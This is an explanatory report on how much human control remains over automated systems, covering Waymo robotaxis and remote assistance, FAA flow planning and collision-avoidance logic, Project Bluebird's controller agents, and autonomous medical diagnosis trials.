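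Waymo told the US Senate that some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour, but had done so only in training (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often their staff help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving depends on people.

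The companies also assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a case in Austin makes this hard to believe. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the NTSB found that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the Waymo car had already stopped and started moving again because of a person's mistake. A human check can add a new way to fail, especially if the software gives the person's answer more weight than its own evidence.

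### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". Answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

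Suppose 1,000 driverless cars request help at the same moment, and 70 human assistants each need 30 seconds to answer one request. They clear 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits in the road for about seven minutes. It may need help again at the next junction where the signals are out. On a normal day the same 70 people would have plenty of time, because cars need help at different times and places. A power cut makes the requests arrive together, so staffing based on ordinary demand is inadequate when help is most needed.

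SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. This may count stops rather than separate cars, since Waymo's whole fleet across all its cities was about 3,000 two months later. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

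Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The software did what its designers intended when it stopped the cars and requested help. Testing one car at a time cannot find this kind of problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to work out which to move first, which an assistant who answers questions about single cars cannot do.

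Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. It later gave them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer human checks. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Reducing them may well be the right change, since a check that comes seven minutes late doesn't protect anyone, but it also means that the cars make more of the decisions themselves as the fleet grows.

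### Closed lanes and school buses

Temporary changes to the road have given Waymo more trouble than ordinary traffic. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). The cars continued to do this, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury.

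One car also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Officers do this by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan remarks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that most drivers who have never seen this still hang back. The traffic code does not tell them to expect it, but they can see what the police are trying to do. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the car failed to track a reason that most human drivers would have recognised.

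On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and, at the end of November, still had no remedy other than keeping them off freeways. Narrowing the cars' approved operating conditions was the only correction certain to keep them out of closed freeway lanes.

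A software correction is much less certain to work. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the violations happened after it.

### Crash rates

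Even so, the cars appear to crash less often than people do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

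The study is based on 64 driverless crashes. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies must report minor crashes that most drivers would not. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

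Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, very close to the independent figure. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, or about three crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo did the analysis, but it used crash reports required by law, and other researchers can download the list of crashes. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It corrects for unreported human crashes only in the figure for all injuries, so the comparison for serious crashes may understate its cars' advantage.

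Both studies support the claim that these cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets, but they provide less evidence about deaths. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show a lower death rate. Waymo has only recently driven that far, and it used many versions of its software to do so. The company's benchmark also excludes freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

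A crash rate also omits harm and danger that don't involve a crash, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay and the eleven closed-lane incidents. California's regulator acted on those incidents before anyone was hurt. This was reasonable even for a fleet with a very low crash rate, because that rate does not measure the risk to construction workers standing in a closed lane.

### The four control questions on the road

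For signals, the city sets the goals and limits, provided someone there reads the reward function and checks whom it leaves out. In a driverless car, the passenger chooses only the destination, and the company decides how cautiously the car drives, within traffic law and the conditions regulators approve. Deciding this gives designers some power over the law. Mecacci and colleagues note that a car trained to imitate human drivers would learn to speed where they speed, and object that designers would then be overruling speed limits that voters had indirectly approved.

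Under Green Light, engineers decide on each change to signal timing. On Interstate 24, the learned system set each speed limit, and a learned signal controller would likewise set each change of the lights. In a driverless car, software controls nearly every action, and remote staff influence a few that the software has flagged.

A person can usually stop a bad signal plan in time, because its harm builds up slowly and a technician can go back to a fixed plan. A person cannot react fast enough to conflicting green lights, but the monitor deals with them. Nobody outside a driverless car can stop it from hitting someone, and a passenger can ask it to pull over but cannot brake. People do have control over the fleet, since Waymo can suspend service and a regulator can bar its cars from freeways. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, under rules California announced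 in April 2026, local officials can also keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. A junction can fall back on flashing lights and leave drivers to manage, but stopping a car is not always safe, because a taxi that stops in a traffic lane may block a fire engine.

Engineers can predict how a signal controller that no longer learns will behave by running it on many patterns of simulated traffic, and the monitor limits the damage from any patterns they left out. People can now predict fairly well how many injury crashes driverless cars will have per million miles in a familiar city. They still cannot predict what a particular car will do when a police officer waves it through a junction and a van then hides the officer from its cameras. A Waymo car had a collision after an officer directing it was briefly hidden from view, and the company then updated the software.

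## Air traffic control: planning, advice and machine orders

An airliner can't stop mid-flight the way a driverless taxi can stop when its software is uncertain, so aviation prevents collisions in layers that act at different times. Hours or days ahead, planners adjust departure times and routes so that no part of the sky receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Minute by minute, controllers tell pilots to turn, climb or descend to keep aircraft apart. If that fails, an onboard device gives the pilots instructions for avoiding each other in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision.

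People have given up different amounts of control in each layer. Planning software makes recommendations that managers can reject, and controllers still decide what instructions to give. Pilots must normally follow the onboard device's instructions, even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Planning flows with SMART

On 22 June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, chose Air Space Intelligence to build two linked systems. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), one gathers flight plans, airline schedules and live positions, and estimates where traffic will exceed capacity. The other, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), uses those data to prevent congestion before aircraft depart. Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational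 Deployment* puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years. It also reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony that SMART adjusts departure times, routes and the times at which flights pass certain points along the way.

A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or a pair manages. If storms will cut a sector's capacity to 30 flights an hour and airlines have scheduled 42, SMART might recommend that seven flights leave later and five fly around the sector. Most of the "conflicts" it predicts are this kind of overcrowding rather than two aircraft about to collide.

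Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA says that SMART uses AI. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, does not specify which parts were trained on data or whether any keep learning in service.

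The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington, and extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November. By then, Pope reports, 180 flights had taken new routes with its help. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four reroutes a day, compared with more than 45,000 daily flights nationwide. The savings depend on the FAA's estimate of how each flight would have gone without the change, and they do not measure safety or controllers' workload.

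Critics have mostly asked for evidence of testing. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress objected that they had seen no safety evaluation. They had also heard that front-line staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They were worried about the choice of Washington because a midair collision there had killed 67 people in January 2025. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) adds that they asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going national. The FAA expanded SMART nationally after 50 days, and its announcement did not answer their questions.

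The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or implementation (BigGo Finance, *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers*, 2026). House Democrats were still asking about testing, training and oversight in late November (Ryan, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, 2026). But Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his concerns (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026), and the heads of Delta and American Airlines support the tool.

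### How a plan limits the controller

Controllers still separate aircraft, as the FAA says, but how much control they have also depends on the plan, which decides how many aircraft reach them, when and by which route. A controller with ten aircraft in her sector can usually resolve a conflict by changing one aircraft's height or route, but with eighteen, another aircraft may already be in the way. She can refuse more traffic, but neighbouring controllers then have to hold it, and refusing doesn't reduce the number of aircraft already in her sector.

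SMART's inputs include controller staffing. Planners could use this information to send fewer flights to a short-handed centre, or to fill every centre to the limit its staffing allows. The FAA wants to ease controllers' workload and to get more capacity out of the existing airspace, and these goals will sometimes conflict. A good plan gives the controller more choices because it removes congestion before it reaches her. But if the plan relies on a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place, she could have to handle both the diverted flights and the storm.

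Managers have time to reject a bad recommendation, as Boston's engineers do with Green Light. But nobody can recheck about 200 data streams by hand, so a manager has to judge whether the result looks reasonable, and automation bias makes the manager more likely to accept it. The chain of reviewers helps only if at least one checks the recommendation rather than relying on the others.

A planner that minimises total delay may keep delaying flights to a small airport, for the same reason that the signal program left one car waiting on the side street. Airlines therefore have an interest in how SMART divides up delay, but shortly before the launch they still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting.

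### Project Bluebird's exam for machine controllers

Automating the controller's own decisions has proved much harder. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that no system in use does this after fifty years of research. Existing tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but leave the controller to work out what to do. The closest to an exception is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol that is not yet in operation. It relies on heuristics, which are problem-solving rules devised by people, rather than on recent machine learning.

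Carvell and colleagues belong to Project Bluebird, a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. They think progress has been slow partly because researchers simplify the task to suit their methods. Bluebird instead gives its programs, which it calls agents, an adapted version of the exam NATS sets for trainee controllers.

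The agents work in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built it from NATS data on more than 20 million flights since 2016, and describe it in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). An agent can give simulated aircraft the instructions that London controllers commonly use, such as to fly a heading, change speed or descend to a given height by a certain point. A simple simulated pilot carries them out, with realistic delays. The twin includes a learned model of how aircraft climb and descend, so two aircraft of the same type do not behave identically.

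For the exam, the researchers recreated the fictional "Medway" sector that NATS uses in its five-month basic course. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human students. Each agent then controls traffic in three thirty-minute simulations. Instructors watch, write a report and grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. A certified assessor considers all the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to master.

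The researchers tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, in January 2025. Hawk failed all four subjects: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Falcon passed only coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height and place. The developers then revised Hawk, and in August 2025 it passed every subject except safety.

### What "ensuring" separation means

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close. Controllers in the basic course must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the assessor noted that Hawk did so throughout. But the assessor also recorded one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk failed to *ensure* separation. Falcon got a similar comment.

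Separation is ensured if the aircraft will stay apart even when the controller gives no further instructions, despite ordinary variations in wind, climb rate or the pilot's reaction time. Suppose two aircraft at the same height should pass six miles apart after one of them turns, which satisfies the minimum. At 480 knots an aircraft covers two miles in 15 seconds, so a pilot who starts the turn 15 seconds late could reduce the gap to about four miles. A careful controller would put one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other before they met, so that the timing of the turn no longer mattered.

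This standard is demanding, but without it a short exam would tell instructors little. If an agent completes three half-hour exercises without a loss of separation, the rule of three shows only that it probably has fewer than two losses an hour, and even a rate well below that would be far too high for passenger flights. Instructors can learn far more from the same ninety minutes by examining what would have happened if a pilot had been slow or the radio had failed. Ensured separation also preserves human control, because it gives a person taking over from a failed agent time to understand the traffic.

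Instructors may differ in judgements like these, so the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and was about as high for agents as for trainees. That is high enough to take the grades seriously, though instructors might still disagree on whether a borderline candidate should pass.

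### Neither candidate was a trained network

Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Its faults were relatively easy to correct because the developers could rewrite a single rule, which they could not have done with a neural network. When the first assessor complained that Hawk's plans were short-term, the developers changed the logic so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in good time. The next assessor noticed the difference.

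Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and heights, then adjusts these plans using an evolutionary search for the most efficient ones that meet its safety and exit requirements. It did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint. But its plans tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that students learn. This could also matter outside the exam, because a human colleague who recognises a technique can foresee the next instruction, but may not be able to if the path came from a search.

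The reported exam results therefore don't yet cover trained software controllers. Carvell and colleagues give results only for Hawk and Falcon, though they mention further agents in development. Pepper and colleagues designed the twin to train controllers as well. It can run 200 times faster than real time, so 10,000 hours of simulated traffic would take about two days. Researchers have already used it to study reinforcement learning.

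### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system in case planning and separation both fail. The standard system, TCAS II, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision looks possible, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

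Engineers wrote TCAS II's logic by hand, as a large set of rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory instead described the problem and had a computer work out the best advice. They specified the possible situations (relative height, vertical speeds, time left and the current advisory), the probability of each situation leading to another, and the penalties for bad outcomes. A near-collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless manoeuvres can create new conflicts and make pilots trust the system less.

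The computer then uses dynamic programming, which solves the problem backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. For a situation s with t steps left, the expected cost of an action a is

C(t, s, a) = cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(t − 1, s′, a′).

The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next, and P is the probability of s′. The computer has already calculated the minimum, which is the cost of the best action from s′.

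A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two aircraft are at the same height, and a collision carries a penalty of 10,000. In every ten seconds without an advisory, they have a 50% chance of drifting safely apart and staying apart. An advisory to climb carries a penalty of 100 and has a 90% chance of separating them.

| Time left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of a climb advisory | Better choice |
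|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,100 | Climb |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 × 1,100 = 550 | 100 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 210 | Climb |
| 30 seconds | 0.5 × 210 = 105 | 100 + 0.1 × 210 = 121 | Wait |

With 30 seconds left, it is better to wait, because the danger may pass by itself and there is still time for two attempts to climb. The 20-second threshold for an alert follows from the penalties, not from a written rule, so whoever sets the penalties has a great deal of control. If the penalty for an advisory were 700 instead of 100, the same calculation would delay the alert until ten seconds were left, and the chance of a collision from the 30-second point would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

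ACAS X stores the results for a very large number of situations in a table. In flight it can only estimate the other aircraft's position and speed, so it weights the entries for several possible situations by their probability and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

The formula resembles the Q-learning used for traffic signals, but Q-learning estimates its values by trying actions, while dynamic programming calculates them from probabilities that engineers supply. ACAS X is therefore not a learning system, although its advice does not come from handwritten rules either. Engineers can look up its advice for any situation in the table, test it on millions of simulated encounters, and change the penalties if they dislike the result. The system would involve learning only if someone replaced the table with a neural network to save memory, as Christensen and colleagues did with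 a similar table.

### Überlingen and whose order prevails

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend just 43 seconds before the collision.

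Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's pilots were already following the controller's instruction to descend. He repeated it, and they kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, 52 of them children.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the accident. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below it, and if both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both crews died in the collision. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued an advisory, and he missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent, which came less than 15 seconds before the collision.

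German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so its pilots had grounds for following the controller. The same kind of contradiction had led to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, but nobody had resolved it before the Tupolev collided.

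In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) required pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of the advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

When a collision may be half a minute away, TCAS should take priority over the controller because it updates every second and gives both crews compatible advice at once. The controller's radar picture can be several seconds old, and he must speak to the crews one after the other. He can see other aircraft that TCAS may not detect and may know why an aircraft is off course, but with so little time left, speed and coordination matter more. A rule that let each crew use its own judgement would again risk one crew following TCAS while the other followed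 the controller, as happened at Überlingen.

The device can still give bad advice despite the ruling. Its advice relies on the other crew's cooperation, and at Überlingen it kept issuing advisories for the Boeing's pilots to descend, and then to descend faster, while the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers later improved the logic for reversing an advisory when both aircraft move in the same direction. The crew can still refuse an advisory, but they have about five seconds to respond and usually cannot see enough to judge the situation better than the device. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

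### Control in each layer

Pilots are much less free to refuse an advisory than managers are to refuse a plan. But engineers can predict the advisory far better than anyone outside the FAA can predict SMART's recommendations.

| | Planning (SMART) | Separation | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets goals and limits? | The FAA, which wants fewer delays and more capacity | Regulators set minimum distances, and controllers set priorities within them | Engineers set rules or costs, and regulators approve the system |
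| Who chooses each action? | Software recommends, and local managers decide | The controller | The device, though pilots usually fly the manoeuvre |
| Can a person stop a bad action in time? | Usually, if a reviewer notices the fault before flights depart | Often, if the controller has ensured separation | Rarely |
| Can anyone foresee behaviour in new situations? | Hard to judge without published test results | Fairly well, because controllers learn standard techniques | Well for encounters that engineers have modelled, less so if a crew disobeys |

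## Automated diagnosis: results issued without a doctor

A patient with a suspicious scan can usually wait a few days for a second opinion, whereas a pilot has about five seconds to respond to a collision warning. There is therefore time for a doctor to check nearly every result that diagnostic software produces, but some makers leave out this check because there are too few doctors.

Diagnostic software can take four roles. As a second reader, it looks for findings that a doctor has missed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a program that compares a radiologist's finished report with the X-ray and flags lung nodules that the report leaves out. As a triage tool, the software sets the order in which X-rays are read. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a radiologist reads every X-ray from a clinic in Singapore, but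 those the software marks as abnormal go to the radiologist the same day and the others by the next day.

Rule-out software issues results for the cases it classifies as normal and refers the rest to a doctor. An autonomous diagnostic system issues both positive and negative results, and no clinician checks them before the patient receives them.

### Whether a human check defeats the purpose

One of Matthias's examples is a program that learned to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely that the program would classify cancer cells as healthy. A false alarm does not kill the patient, but it can cost her money and leave her afraid for weeks.

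In a footnote, Matthias rejects having an expert verify every diagnosis, because a place that had such an expert would not need the machine. This is a good argument against checking every biopsy, but an expert could still check some of them. Suppose the program classifies 150 out of 1,000 biopsies as cancerous. A pathologist in a distant city could examine the images of those 150 before anyone starts treatment, and remove most of the false alarms with 15% of the work of checking them all.

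She would not find the cancers that the program missed among the other 850. She could estimate how common they are by reading a random sample, but even if she found none in 300 images, she could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below 1%.

### How IDx-DR reaches a result

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR, which lets primary care clinics test for the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore.

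A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each retina, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks whether the four images are good enough. If three attempts fail, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times.

Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then search the images for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. The developers trained the networks on more than a million patches of retinal images. Another learned model combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. If the images are still too poor, the system reports that instead. Engineers can test each detector on its own, which they could not do with a single network that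 went straight from photograph to diagnosis.

IDx-DR uses a fixed model with a preset threshold. It is approved for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss. The clinic has to apply these limits, because a photograph of the retina does not show whether the patient has had blurred vision.

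### The pivotal trial

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye ran the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a depth scan of each retina. Three expert readers graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the system's result. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the software so that IDx could not alter it.

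The researchers could compare both results for 819 people. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, the share of people with the disease that it detected (sensitivity) was 87.2%, and the share of people without the disease that it cleared (specificity) was 90.7%.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its target of 85% sensitivity. Its estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. More reassuringly, the system missed only one of 38 patients with sight-threatening disease, or four of 51 if patients identified by the depth scans are included.

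An almost identical system had reached 97% in the laboratory, where experts judged the same photographs as the software. In the trial, the experts had better and wider pictures, so they could find disease that the clinic's photographs did not show. The trial's lower figure is therefore more useful to a patient, because it measures how well the software detects disease rather than how well it agrees with experts about the same photographs.

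The system also checks only for retinopathy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. A patient could easily take that result to mean that her eyes are healthy.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have more than mild retinopathy:

- With the disease: 100 × 0.872 ≈ 87 true positives, leaving 13 missed cases.
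- Without the disease: 900 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 84 false positives, leaving 816 true negatives.

The clinic refers 171 people, about half of them unnecessarily. Those referred unnecessarily lose some time and may worry, but a specialist examines them before any treatment. The 13 missed patients are among the 829 people who receive a negative result, and they have no particular reason to see a doctor before their next annual test.

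The maker could reduce either missed cases or unnecessary referrals, while increasing the other, by changing the threshold, the score above which a result is positive. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95% and reduced specificity to 80%, the clinic would miss 5 people instead of 13 but refer 180 healthy people instead of 84. This might be a good exchange in a city with many eye specialists, but where patients wait six months for the only specialist, the extra referrals would delay treatment for people who need it. The maker and the FDA settled on one threshold for every clinic in advance, and a doctor who uses the system cannot change it.

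Without the software, more than 13 of the 100 patients with the disease could be missed. Earlier studies found that ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. If half of the 100 patients went to an ophthalmologist who found 73% of cases, doctors would find about 37. The software finds 87, but it helps only those who then go to the specialist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous testing raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100% in a randomised trial called ACCESS. This is a strong result for access to testing, but it does not measure how much sight the testing saved.

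### Breast screening with one reader fewer

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, so it served both for triage and as an extra reader.

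*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and did 44% less reading. They might still have missed dangerous cancers, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

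Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI support. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI support, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, whether found at screening or between screenings, that screening caught. With AI support, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If only the number of interval cancers had changed, it would have been 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.55), or about 76%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Many of these were small invasive tumours, which screening is meant to catch, but some might never have harmed the woman, and only longer follow-up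 can show how many.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing one of two readers but provides little evidence about replacing both. Its results also do not automatically apply elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of software working alone and finds an AUC of about 0.89. The AUC is the probability that the software scores a random woman with cancer higher than a random woman without it. In a new setting, the AUC could plausibly be from 0.73 to 0.96. England has started a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

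### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports and signs off normal chest X-rays without a doctor and sends all others to a radiologist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. ChestLink received the CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe, in March 2022.

Danish researchers tested ChestLink on old X-rays from 1,529 patients. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that it cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%, with a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal ones. It wrongly cleared ten X-rays. Nine had minor findings, and the tenth showed faint signs of pneumonia that the hospital's report had also missed. Oxipit describes a Finnish test on 9,579 primary care patients in which ChestLink cleared 36.4% of normal X-rays with 99.8% sensitivity.

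How many X-rays such software can clear depends on how many misses the hospital accepts. In 2024 the same Danish group tried three thresholds for another commercial tool on 1,961 patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the percentages, which work out roughly as follows:

| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared, out of 730 | Abnormal X-rays missed, out of 1,231 |
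|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99% | 344 | 12 |
| 98% | 385 | 25 |

Lowering the system's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% leaves radiologists with 165 fewer X-rays to read, but the system misses disease in about 11 more patients. Lowering it further to 98% adds about as many misses again and removes only 41 more X-rays from the radiologists' workload. A lower setting benefits radiologists and patients in the queue but harms the patients whose disease is missed.

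The hospitals' own reports had missed 158 of the abnormal X-rays, far more than the software at any of these settings. But when the researchers set the software to miss as many as the radiologists, its mistakes were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's situation (RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024)). Software that issues unchecked reports therefore has to miss fewer cases than a radiologist to be equally safe.

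Misses can look rarer than they are when researchers report them as a share of all X-rays. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a tool at five NHS hospital sites for a year without using its results for care. They found 31 clinically significant misses among 63,083 X-rays, a rate of 0.05%. But the tool called only 12,422 of these X-rays normal, and a miss can happen only among those. For a patient who gets an automatic "normal" report, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

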